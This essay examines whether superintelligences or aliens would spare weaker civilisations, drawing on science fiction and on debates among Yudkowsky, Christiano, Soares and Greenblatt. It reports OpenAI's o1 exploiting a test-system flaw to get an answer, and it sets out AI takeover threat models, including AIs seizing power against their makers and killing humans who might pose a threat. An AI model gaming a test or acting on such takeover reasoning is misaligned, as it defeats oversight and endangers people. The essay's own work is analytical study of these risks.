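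His main practical conclusion is that humans should try to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms and cooperates with its members. He thinks the host might let citizens use part of their resources as they please. The host might also want humans to build such a machine, and so dislike delays that make it much more likely that they never will. Short pauses would worry it less. At the extreme, a machine fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it judged that the host would prefer this.

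That machine would be acting on a guess about beings it might never have met. If the host did not exist or did not care, humans could needlessly lose what they had built the machine to protect. Bostrom recommends humility, which also applies to guesses about what the host wants. A machine that cooperates readily with any strangers it meets, and otherwise looks after its makers, would probably offend few hosts and would still be useful if there were none.

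## What a story can and cannot show

Bostrom has to guess what beings that nobody has met would want. Novelists also guess, and then they decide who wins. Vinge had the Countermeasure kill the Blight, and Liu had Cheng Xin's mercy lead to disaster. Both outcomes were invented, which raises the question of what such books can teach about strong and weak civilisations.

### A mind nobody can write

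Vinge ran into this difficulty at the start of his career. In 1966 the magazine editor John W. Campbell published Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent through a link to a computer. Vinge then proposed a story about the first human with such a link. Vinge later recalled that Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

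A novelist can easily describe a character who is stronger or richer than he is, but to show a cleverer character's reasoning, he has to do that reasoning himself. He can spend a month on a plan that the character makes in a second, or start from the solution to a puzzle and work backwards to the clues. These methods can imitate a fast mind, but not one that thinks in a different way. In Vinge's comparison, a dog would probably still write about dogs after working for a thousand years on a novel about people.

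Vinge found two ways to avoid portraying superhuman minds directly. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters travel into the future inside sealed bubbles where no time passes, and come out to find that everybody else has vanished, possibly in a singularity they missed. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he moved the superhuman minds to the Transcend, so that a librarian like Ravna could still affect events in the regions below. Readers meet Old One, one of these minds, mostly through its business at Relay and the man it rebuilt, and never have to follow its thoughts.

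The Zones therefore solved a writing problem for Vinge. He had a strong reason to put a barrier in his galaxy whether or not he thought one likely, so its presence in the novel is no evidence that real physics protects weaker civilisations, though the idea could still be true.

### What plots need

Most readers want protagonists who have some chance of winning. In a 2002 passage quoted in Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating monsters or robots, but less fun to watch.

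A writer who wants a contest has to keep the two sides fairly evenly matched or give the stronger side a fatal weakness. The Blight is too contemptuous of humans to notice in time what they are loading onto their ship. The Trisolarans can destroy a fleet with one probe but can't stop a sociologist from threatening to broadcast their position. The Superhappies reach humanity through a link that one human crew can cut. Real superintelligences might have weaknesses like these, but the fictional ones have them mainly because their authors needed a contest. Indifference also makes a poor plot, so beings who neither help nor harm anyone tend to stay in the background.

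A made-up example shows how large the resulting bias could be. Suppose the weak would survive only 1 conflict in 100, and writers imagine plots in the same proportion. Of 10,000 plots, the weak survive in 100. If publishers accept half of those and only 1 per cent of the other 9,900, they publish 50 novels in which the weak survive and 99 in which they don't. A reader who counted endings would estimate the chance of survival at about a third, more than thirty times the true rate.

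Unhappy endings are also a biased sample. Yudkowsky and Soares told the story of Sable to convince readers of a danger, and its ending, like Vinge's, is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias just by assuming that things would go worse than they do in novels.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The LessWrong entry on generalising from fictional evidence defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected for a story. Yudkowsky coined the term in a 2003 talk. In his essay, he accepts that storytelling distorts the future in particular ways but argues that correcting for these would not be enough, because stories contain no probabilities. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and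 a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A forecaster has to think in roughly this way, but a novelist can't answer "I don't know" and has to pick one weapon, even if the characters are ignorant.

Each detail a writer adds makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Readers then refer to all these details together by a short name, such as "the Matrix", and the story begins to feel like a single idea.

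Yudkowsky calls the scenario of that film, in which machines keep people in capsules, a 100-bit proposition. Each bit halves the field, so the scenario is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. Somebody would need 98 bits of evidence just to bring the odds in its favour up to 1 to 4. Ten more bits would then raise them to 256 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the work therefore goes into finding a possibility that deserves attention, and a person who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped it. (The figure of 100 is an illustration, and a reader who took a simpler claim from the film would need less evidence for it.)

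Yudkowsky also objects to the way films frame a discussion. People who start from *The Matrix* imagine a long war with robot armies and ask which side will win, rather than which of many possible minds somebody might build or whether a superintelligence would need an army. Others mention *The Terminator* as if it were a historical precedent. They never took the films for a prophecy, since they didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yet when they hear about a very intelligent machine, they ask whether such a machine didn't already cause a nuclear war.

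Yudkowsky caught himself doing something similar. In a discussion of brain-computer links, somebody argued that Vinge did not expect them to add much intelligence, since Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was arguing as if Tunç were real. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç this way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with Vinge's best forecast. Campbell's letter suggests one such reason, which is that Vinge might not have been able to write a fully equipped Tunç.

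The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's own fiction. In "That Alien Message", the humans escape because he chose to give the aliens a postal service and careless laboratories.

### Stories as thought experiments

Readers don't have to treat a story as a sample of what usually happens. Scientists also invent cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes the central puzzle about such cases as how anyone can learn about reality just by thinking.

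In a famous example, Galileo supposed that heavier bodies fall faster, as followers of Aristotle believed, and imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo could find this contradiction by reasoning alone, but he would have had to drop something to find out how fast stones fall.

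In *Understanding*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (1993) calls literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments". She says a good experiment makes a feature that is normally hard to notice stand out. Light travels at a constant speed, for example, but nobody learns this by looking at a torch. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley made the constancy noticeable by timing light over equal distances in different directions. Elgin thinks a fictional character can do the same for a motive. People's motives are usually mixed, but Shakespeare's Iago shows malevolence in a nearly pure form, like copper refined in a laboratory. *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2009), an anthology edited by the philosopher Susan Schneider, uses science fiction in much this way, as a source of thought experiments about minds, persons and reality.

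Yudkowsky made the Superhappies kind, without the greed, cruelty and stupidity that usually accompany conquest, yet the humans are still in danger. The story shows that we can't assume a kind superintelligence would be safe, but not how common such beings might be.

An author, like an experimenter, does not fully control the result. Elgin points out that Michelson and Morley meant to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and instead gave physicists grounds to doubt that it existed. Yudkowsky called the second ending of *Three Worlds Collide* the true one, yet many readers prefer the first. A writer who sets up a case fairly can lose the argument, which makes fiction somewhat better than plain assertion.

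A long story also tests whether a set of assumptions is consistent, because the author has to follow them for hundreds of pages. But some authors apply this test loosely. Vinge admitted in his notes that he did not quite see why the Blight had stopped growing, and he still published the novel. Even perfect consistency proves only that something is possible, since Banks's galaxy and Liu's are both fairly consistent but cannot both be ours.

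On Elgin's account, a sample can display only the features it has, so a Jackson Pollock painting can show how paint drips but not how fast light travels. A novel by a human contains no superhuman thinking, so it cannot be a sample of it. It can, however, contain a predicament, such as having to trust a guardian whose purpose nobody can check.

Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reject the comparison between fiction and experiments. They argue that a good experiment removes whatever might distort the result, whereas a novel is full of emotion, symbols and subplots. They cite research in which people's moral judgements changed with the victims' nationality and were harsher when people could identify the victims. The way a case was framed affected even professional philosophers. If such details can sway people in a one-paragraph thought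 experiment, a novel should sway them more.

The focus of *A Fire Upon the Deep* may sway its readers' moral judgement. Vinge spends hundreds of pages on two lost children, whose names and fears every reader knows, and very few on the trillions of people whom the Countermeasure kills. Readers could easily finish the book thinking those deaths were acceptable, but they might well hesitate if they met the same choice as a bare description, with the numbers and no children.

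Borstner and Todorović recommend extracting the thought experiment from the fiction and testing it separately. One of their cases is Ursula Le Guin's *The Matter of Seggri*, about a planet with sixteen women for every man. A philosopher doesn't need Le Guin's characters to ask how such a society would organise itself. Their approach is sensible, but the extracted version may leave out something important. A summary of the Culture's intervention among the Chelgrians might mention a reform and a civil war but omit the widower who seeks revenge years later. Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, argues that examples from fiction can sometimes benefit philosophy. They have at least one advantage over cases that philosophers invent, because the philosopher who borrows an example did not write it to suit her own argument.

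### How well science-fiction writers predict

Novelists might still be unusually good at predicting the future, which would give their expectations some weight. Isaac Asimov did not claim this ability. According to the Big Issue, he liked to point out that his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would climb the mountain, appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

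In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, scored the predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the study because sceptics often point to the poor record of past futurists. He wanted authors famous for entertaining people, since a list of famous forecasters would favour those who had happened to be right.

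Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Its scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend to go by). Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and exclude ambiguous ones from the success rate. The predictions about how technology would interact with the economy and culture are the total minus those about what technology could do.

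| Author | All predictions | What technology could do | Economy and culture | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth, but thought in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

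Karnofsky considers Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and concludes that the record is fine overall, though he admits that there is no clear standard for "fine". A 50 per cent success rate can be excellent or worthless depending on how surprising the predictions were, and the difficulty ratings are the scorers' guesses about what people expected at the time. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average. If ambiguous cases count as failures, Asimov's success rate falls to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28.

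Scorers can also disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and was generally harsher. Since Spicer had adjusted his instructions to the model to bring its scores closer to Arb's, fully independent scorers might agree less often.

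Arb's study excluded fiction, so it provides little evidence about novels. It measures how accurate three novelists were when they were trying to predict correctly. All three did better on what machines could do than on how machines would affect the economy and culture, and how the strong treat the weak is closer to the second kind of question. The study did not test any predictions about what a superintelligence would do to anyone.

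### Keep the mechanism, ignore the ending

Readers can therefore use a story's mechanism and the conditions under which it works, but never its outcome. The mechanism is a claim that if certain conditions hold, something else will happen, and readers can look for evidence about those conditions outside the story.

| Story | Mechanism | Conditions to check elsewhere | Outcome to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
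| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | A powerful mind dies when its hardware stops working | An opponent can disable the hardware everywhere the mind runs | The Blight dies |
| *The Dark Forest* | Fear leads peaceful neighbours to strike first | Strikes usually succeed, nobody can prove their intentions, and no witness punishes the striker | Unknown hunters destroy stars |
| Sable | A machine gains power by persuading people to help it | People will work for a stranger without checking what the work is for | Everybody dies |
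| *Childhood's End* | A guardian with a hidden purpose behaves like a kind one | The weak cannot learn the purpose in any other way | The last children leave and Earth perishes |

A critic of the Sable story, for instance, should ask how carefully laboratories check their orders, which investigators could find out. Yudkowsky and Soares chose whether everybody dies at the end.

*Three Worlds Collide* has two endings, which makes it a good reminder to ignore a story's outcome. The species, their values and their weapons are the same in both, and the endings differ only because the Confessor stuns a different person in each.

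## Whether the strong have reason to spare or trade with the weak

The Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky built a novel on alien indifference by leaving the aliens out. In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), unseen visitors come to six places around the world and are gone within two days. They leave behind the Zones, areas of a few square kilometres full of inexplicable objects and deadly traps. Valentine Pilman, a physicist, compares the visit to a picnic in which people stop their car in a meadow, eat, drink and play music, and drive away in the morning. The animals and insects that hid in terror all night then creep out and find oil stains and old spark plugs. The Publishers Weekly review of the 2012 translation sums up his theory as aliens who dumped their trash like careless tourists.

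Some of the rubbish is useful. People run their cars on everlasting batteries from the Zones, and smugglers called stalkers risk their lives to fetch more. Other effects of the visit are lethal, and no one understands them. In one of Pilman's examples, a barber who was in a Zone during the visit moves to another city, and within a year most of his customers die in accidents and crimes. The visitors did not want these deaths and presumably never learned of them.

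Pilman is not very worried, though he admits that somebody may one day bring out an object that makes life on Earth unbearable. *Roadside Picnic Cold War Anxieties and Cultural Legacies* (Campbell, 2024) quotes him calling humanity as a whole "too stable a system" for anything to upset. He may be right about visitors who stay for two days, but indifference protects the weak only where the strong have no use for the place they live in. A motorway does much more damage to a meadow than a picnic does, even if its builders are no more hostile to the insects than the picnickers were.

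### What trade can and cannot protect

The weak would be safer if the strong had a use for *them*. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect this, since two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) illustrates the law with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

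| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with the same food as before for less work, even though Freedonia is faster at making both.

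In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Both therefore gain if Sylvania trades hot dogs to Freedonia for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each, and here they trade at two.

Freedonia would still gain from trade if it were a thousand times faster at both jobs, but its saving would shrink from an hour to 3.6 seconds. If explaining the order to the Sylvanians took longer than that, Freedonia would do better to make its own hot dogs. A superintelligence might likewise find humans too slow to trade with. If it thought a million times faster than they did, it would wait more than eleven days of its own time for every second they took to reply.

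The example also assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Suppose instead that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields, and that with them it could make all its food in 20 hours. Seizing the fields would save it six hours, whereas trade saves it one. Freedonia would therefore gain more from conquest than from trade unless conquest took at least five hours of work. A larger capability gap reduces the work needed for conquest, and it probably also increases what the stronger side can do with the land. As Yudkowsky points out, Ricardo's law did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

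*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* rightly concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection, but that trade adds no further protection. It also explains why countries are a misleading comparison. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild, so even a selfish conqueror has a reason to leave most people alive. A superintelligence that could quickly build better workers and factories would not have that reason.

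Even peaceful trade may not earn the weaker side enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone earns. If a machine can do a person's daily work for one cent's worth of electricity, nobody has a reason to pay that person more than a cent. Horses were in roughly this position once cars became common, and their numbers fell sharply. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that anyone who can force people to work doesn't have to pay them at all.

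### Trading with ants

Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, disputes a common argument that superintelligences wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. People who make this argument usually mean that ants have nothing humans want, or nothing humans couldn't simply take. Grace argues that this is mostly wrong, because ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops, look for leaks inside walls, and get out of people's kitchens. Humans can kill ants, but can't force them to do any of these things.

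Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging for themselves. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal of about 1.5 kilograms in a few weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than that, so the colony could keep it clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour.

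On her account, humans do not trade with ants because the two cannot communicate. Nobody can tell the ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. A superintelligence, by contrast, could communicate with humans in their own languages. In Doucet's *We Trade With Ants*, the first of a series of short stories, a retired Texas engineer makes communication possible by building devices that let insects signal to him.

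Grace is right that ants can do things humans can't, and her example undermines the idea that the powerful never gain anything from the weak. It is less reassuring about superintelligences, because she concedes that humans may eventually have no comparable skill to offer an AI. She thinks this may not happen until well after AI becomes very powerful, so trade might protect humans for some time.

Getting out of the way is the service that humans could go on offering longest. If asking them to move is easier than killing them, even a selfish machine might ask. But they would need somewhere to go, and a machine that wanted the whole planet could not offer them another part of it. They would also have to trust the machine to keep the bargain after they had moved.

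### What Earth's sunlight is worth

The weak might survive even if they have nothing to sell, because a superintelligence with the whole solar system at its disposal would give up very little by sparing one small planet. For example, suppose it builds a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and captures its light. If it left a hole so that Earth still got sunshine, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light.

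Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*R*². At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/*d*)² / 4.

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, *R*/*d* is about 0.0000427. Squaring this and dividing by four gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

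Yudkowsky accepts this figure but thinks it gives no reason to expect mercy. He compares it with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily spare the money, but that alone will not make him send it to a stranger. He might spend it on something he wanted, and Yudkowsky's point is that the decision depends almost entirely on what he wants. A superintelligence that cared about humans would not need the resources of a large solar system to keep them alive. At about 100 watts per person, eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

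Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think a superintelligence would want all the sunlight rather than a comfortable amount. The chess program Stockfish has no passions, yet it contests every pawn, because a search for winning positions has no built-in point at which to ease off. A company that built an easygoing machine would see it as a failure and replace it with a more ambitious one. Even a lazy superintelligence might build an energetic servant, since that could take the least effort. And if there are many superintelligences, one greedy one would be enough to take all the sunlight.

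He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start the program, and got the answer. The case is good evidence that training on hard problems can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that a machine will want ever more energy, because o1 was working on a task it had been given.

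He concludes that if superintelligences do not care about humans at all, they will not spare Earth just because doing so would take few resources. That seems correct, since an agent has no reason to give up even a billionth of its resources for something it does not value. But because sparing Earth would take so little, an agent that cares only slightly about humans may have reason enough to do it.

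### How much concern would be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this reply in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which was partly an answer to Grace. Soares had argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them for the energy in living things, or by using up the Sun. Christiano guessed that killing them would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, because an AI that built its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month.

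Suppose an agent would give up at most a fraction *w* of its resources so that the weak survive, and their survival requires a fraction *c*. The agent spares them when *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is one in a billion and *w* is one in a million, the agent is willing to give up a thousand times as much as their survival requires, even though it cares very little about them.

Christiano thinks humans easily pass this test. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that to preserve wild places or to honour gods that most other people don't believe in. Humans do kill cows, but they gain food and profit worth much more than a trillionth of their income. He also argues that the only highly intelligent species observed so far has at least this much concern for the weak, so it would be odd to feel sure that AIs will have a million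 times less. An AI might also have particular reasons to care about humans, because they would be its only makers, whereas the stranger asking Arnault for $77 is one of billions who could ask.

Soares replied that how much an AI cares matters less than what it cares about. An AI might care about something that resembles humans and build a version of them that it likes better. He compared this with people who want to protect nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might end up with creatures very unlike the original ones. Elsewhere he wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become beings that understand friendship. Yudkowsky's Superhappies treat humans in much this way, and their concern is far greater than a millionth.

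This is a strong objection to the idea that slight concern would bring security, since security includes not being remade. It is weaker as an argument for extinction, because an agent with vast resources could remake some of the fish and leave the rest alone. The original kind would disappear only if the agent disliked the original fish or did not care about them at all.

A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a discussion from September 2024, argued that because humans range from the Buddha to Stalin, an AI that inherited a little human kindness could still behave in many ways. The contributor asked how many of your children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. Most people who are fond of dogs would probably do it at some point, so an urgent need can override a real concern. But a superintelligence that controlled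 the solar system would probably be more like a rich dog owner with plenty of food.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated the likelihood of these possibilities, assuming that AIs had already seized nearly all power against their makers' wishes. He guessed that there was about an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own values or from deals with distant agents, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a small motive would not be enough. He therefore put the chance that a small motive exists and suffices at about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

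He had in mind several situations in which a small motive to save humans would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that losing a month mattered a great deal to it. It might be in an industrial race in which any delay would lose it a large share of the prize. Or it might simply never get round to saving anybody, as people and organisations often fail to act on wishes that would take few resources but are far from their main business. Slight concern might also do less for humans than people hope, because a machine could keep them in a shelter while its factories boiled the oceans.

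After adding the chance that AIs would kill people during the takeover or would actively want them dead, Greenblatt estimated that about half of all people would die and that humans had about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. These are rough guesses, and they depend heavily on his first figure, the chance that AIs would care even a little. One commenter put that chance at only 10 to 15 per cent. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, this lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

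Levin recalls in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that the post provoked a lot of discussion. A later estimate in the debate put the expected share of people who would die after a takeover at about 89 per cent, partly because a discovery in physics might change a superintelligence's whole picture of the world, and its aims as a result. Nobody has evidence that could settle which figure is nearest. Christiano relies on a single observed species, while his critics rely on their sense of how many different minds are possible.

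### Kind and selfish aliens

Aliens would not have learned anything from humans, so any concern they had for humans would have to come from their own history. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) examined how contact could go. They assumed that aliens able to reach or signal Earth would probably be much more advanced than humans, so the outcome would depend mainly on what the aliens wanted.

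They divided the outcomes of contact with aliens into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. Humans would benefit just from learning that aliens exist, and might benefit much more if the aliens shared their science or helped to cure diseases. Even hostile aliens could do humans good if they attacked and lost, because humans could study the equipment they left behind. Contact would be neutral if the aliens hid, or if their messages were so dull that the public lost interest. It might also be neutral if the aliens needed looking after, like those stranded in the film *District 9*, who live in a refugee camp and annoy their hosts.

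Aliens might harm humans unintentionally by bringing a disease or an invasive species, losing control of their own AI, or crushing humans by accident. The Strugatskys' picnickers are an example of aliens who do unintended harm. Baum and his colleagues divided aliens who do harm on purpose into selfish ones, who value only their own civilisation, and universalist ones, who value the same things equally wherever they occur.

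| Ethics | Why they might spare or help humans | Why they might harm humans |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Humans amuse them, or make good customers | They want Earth's resources, or want no rivals |
| Universalist | They value human lives as much as their own | They could support more lives without humans, or think humans endanger others |

Universalist aliens are the more surprising danger. If they valued every conscious life equally, and Earth's resources could support either eight billion humans or eighty billion members of a smaller species, they might replace the humans even without any bias against them. Aliens who valued civilisations for their own sake would normally want to preserve human civilisation, but they might destroy it if they thought it would spread through the galaxy and wipe out several others. They would prefer to strike early, while humans still lived on a single planet.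 Liu's hunters also prefer to strike early, but out of fear for themselves.

Baum and colleagues see some reasons for hope. Civilisations that grow as fast as they can may exhaust their resources and collapse, so those that last may have learned restraint and have little need of Earth. The exception would be a civilisation that expanded at exactly the fastest sustainable pace and consumed whatever lay in its path. They give no probabilities, and warn that their long list of harmful cases does not mean that harm is likely.

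It also advises humans not to look like a rapidly expanding civilisation, and to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, which distant observers could detect in Earth's atmosphere. This advice might work with universalist aliens who were worried for other peoples. It would not deter selfish ones, who might even be encouraged to learn that humans planned to stay small.

### In the way, or a threat

Nearly all the arguments that the strong would lose little by sparing the weak assume that the weak are only an obstacle. Soares gave another reason for killing them. A civilisation that has just built one superintelligence might build a second, which could endanger the first even if humans alone could not.

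Suppose that leaving humans free gives a superintelligent machine a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything it has. Its expected loss from sparing them is then about one ten-thousandth of its resources, or 100,000 times the billionth it might give up by leaving them sunlight and air. A machine willing to give up a millionth of its resources to keep humans alive would therefore spare them if they were harmless, but kill them if they posed this risk.

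Another commenter on Soares's post replied that the machine could guard humans instead of killing them. Several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what the people themselves need, and far less than a trillionth of everything the machine controlled. Sparing humans would then take few resources after all, so slight concern for them might be enough. The humans would survive, but they would not be fully secure, because they would be permanently under guard and ruled by someone else.

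The machine also cannot rely on the guards until they exist. A machine only a little ahead of humans has no such force and may be unsure of winning, so it has more reason to kill people than it will have later. Christiano and Greenblatt both expect weaker AIs to be more likely to kill many people during a takeover. Sable releases its virus at that stage, while humans are still a threat, but the last humans die merely because they are in the way.

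## Whether rivalry among superintelligences protects anyone

Sable has no equals, so nobody can stop it once it has overtaken its makers. A world with several superintelligences might go differently. Rivals can compete for the help of weaker peoples, prevent one another from conquering them, or be too busy with one another to trouble anyone else. They can also use weaker peoples as tools, fight on their planets, or treat them as a prize. Novelists have imagined all of these outcomes, and in their books a single people often experiences both the benefits and the harms.

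Whether rivalry lowers the risk depends partly on how many of the rivals must agree before they can destroy a weaker civilisation. Suppose three superintelligences share a region, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of wanting humans dead.

| Who is able to destroy humans | Chance that humans die |
|---|---|
| A single ruler with no rivals | 30% |
| Any one of the three, acting alone | 66% |
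| Any two of the three together | 22% |
| Only all three together | 3% |

Humans are safer under rivals than under a single ruler if the rivals can block one another, but less safe if each rival can act alone. The figures also depend on the three rivals forming their wishes independently. If they all came from the same process and always wanted the same thing, the chance would be 30 per cent in every row.

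### The TechnoCore

In Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), humans depend on the TechnoCore, a society of AIs that peacefully left human control more than three centuries before the story begins. *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words* (Otero i Besolí, 2024) describes the TechnoCore as a hive mind that controls most aspects of the Hegemony, the main human state. But its members disagree sharply about what to do with humans.

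Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* names three factions: the Stables, the Volatiles and the Ultimates. The Ultimates care only about building an Ultimate Intelligence, a machine that would know everything. TV Tropes describes a stalemate in which the Stables want to go on living with humans, the Volatiles want to exterminate them, and the Ultimates want to keep them for now as a possible component of the new machine. Killing humans seems to require two factions to agree, and for a long time only the Volatiles are in favour. Human safety therefore depends on the Ultimates, who have no objection to the killing once humans stop being useful.

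By the end of the second novel, the Volatiles and the Ultimates have decided to keep a few million slaves underground on nine planets and use their brains for computing, according to Meina Gladstone, who leads the Hegemony. More than a hundred billion people live in the Hegemony's network of worlds, so fewer than one in ten thousand would survive.

Humans are in a poor position to resist because they have arranged their lives around the farcasters, portals between planets that the Core builds and runs. Martin Silenus, a poet, once owned a house with thirty-eight rooms on thirty-six worlds. Auramo (2013), in *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine*, quotes an AI called Ummon, who compares such gifts to the rifles, horses and blankets that the Sioux accepted from white Americans but could not make. A representative of the Core tells Gladstone that declaring war on it would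 be like a fish declaring war on water, or a driver attacking his car. She replies that her grandfather once shot the family vehicle because it would not start.

The Core also turns humans against one another. It wants to kill the Ousters, who live in deep space and are the only human group it does not dominate. It uses fake Ouster fleets to attack dozens of worlds in the Hegemony, whose people rely on the Core, then offers the frightened government a bomb that kills only humans, for use against the real Ousters.

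Gladstone learns the Core's location from Joseph Severn, an artificial human made by the Core. Its AIs live inside the farcaster system, so she orders her forces to destroy the system. Auramo quotes a passage about parents who had gone to work that morning and would now get home eleven years late. Children at school a few minutes away would grow up before they saw their families again. One religious leader had built a shelter deep in a mountain to wait for the end of the world, and its air came only through a portal. Riots break out across the former network, and Gladstone lets the rioters kill her.

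The Core survives even this. In Simmons's two sequels, set almost three centuries later, it controls most humans through a corrupt Church, which offers members a parasite that resurrects them.

The stalemate among the Core's factions probably kept humans alive for three hundred years. The divisions also produced informants such as Ummon, who tells a human detective about the factions and their plans. Without inside help, humans would have struggled to surprise the Core, which, according to Shmoop, can forecast nearly 99 per cent of human events for up to two centuries. But no faction helped humans to manage without the farcasters, and even the Stables, who wanted to live with humans, had little reason to want them to be able to leave.

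### Allies, prizes and bystanders

A superintelligence that could easily defeat humans might still want their help against an equal. Suppose two of them are competing for a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and human help would raise one side's chance of winning by one in a million. That help is worth 100,000 stars on average to that side, so it could be very generous to one small planet and still gain.

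But only one side can win, so human help that raises one side's chances lowers the other's by the same amount. The rival would therefore also give up as much as 100,000 stars to stop humans from helping. It could do this by making them a better offer or by destroying the Earth. The fate of humans then depends on whether it is easier to protect a planet or to destroy one.

Weak countries have sometimes benefited from such competition. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union helped pay instead. In 1972 President Anwar Sadat sent thousands of Soviet military advisers home, and by the end of the decade Egypt was receiving large amounts of American aid. Both superpowers wanted something from Egypt, and it was free to refuse either of them. A people living beside a superintelligence might not have that freedom. A superintelligence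 that could persuade them of almost anything, or alter their minds directly, would not need to bid for their support.

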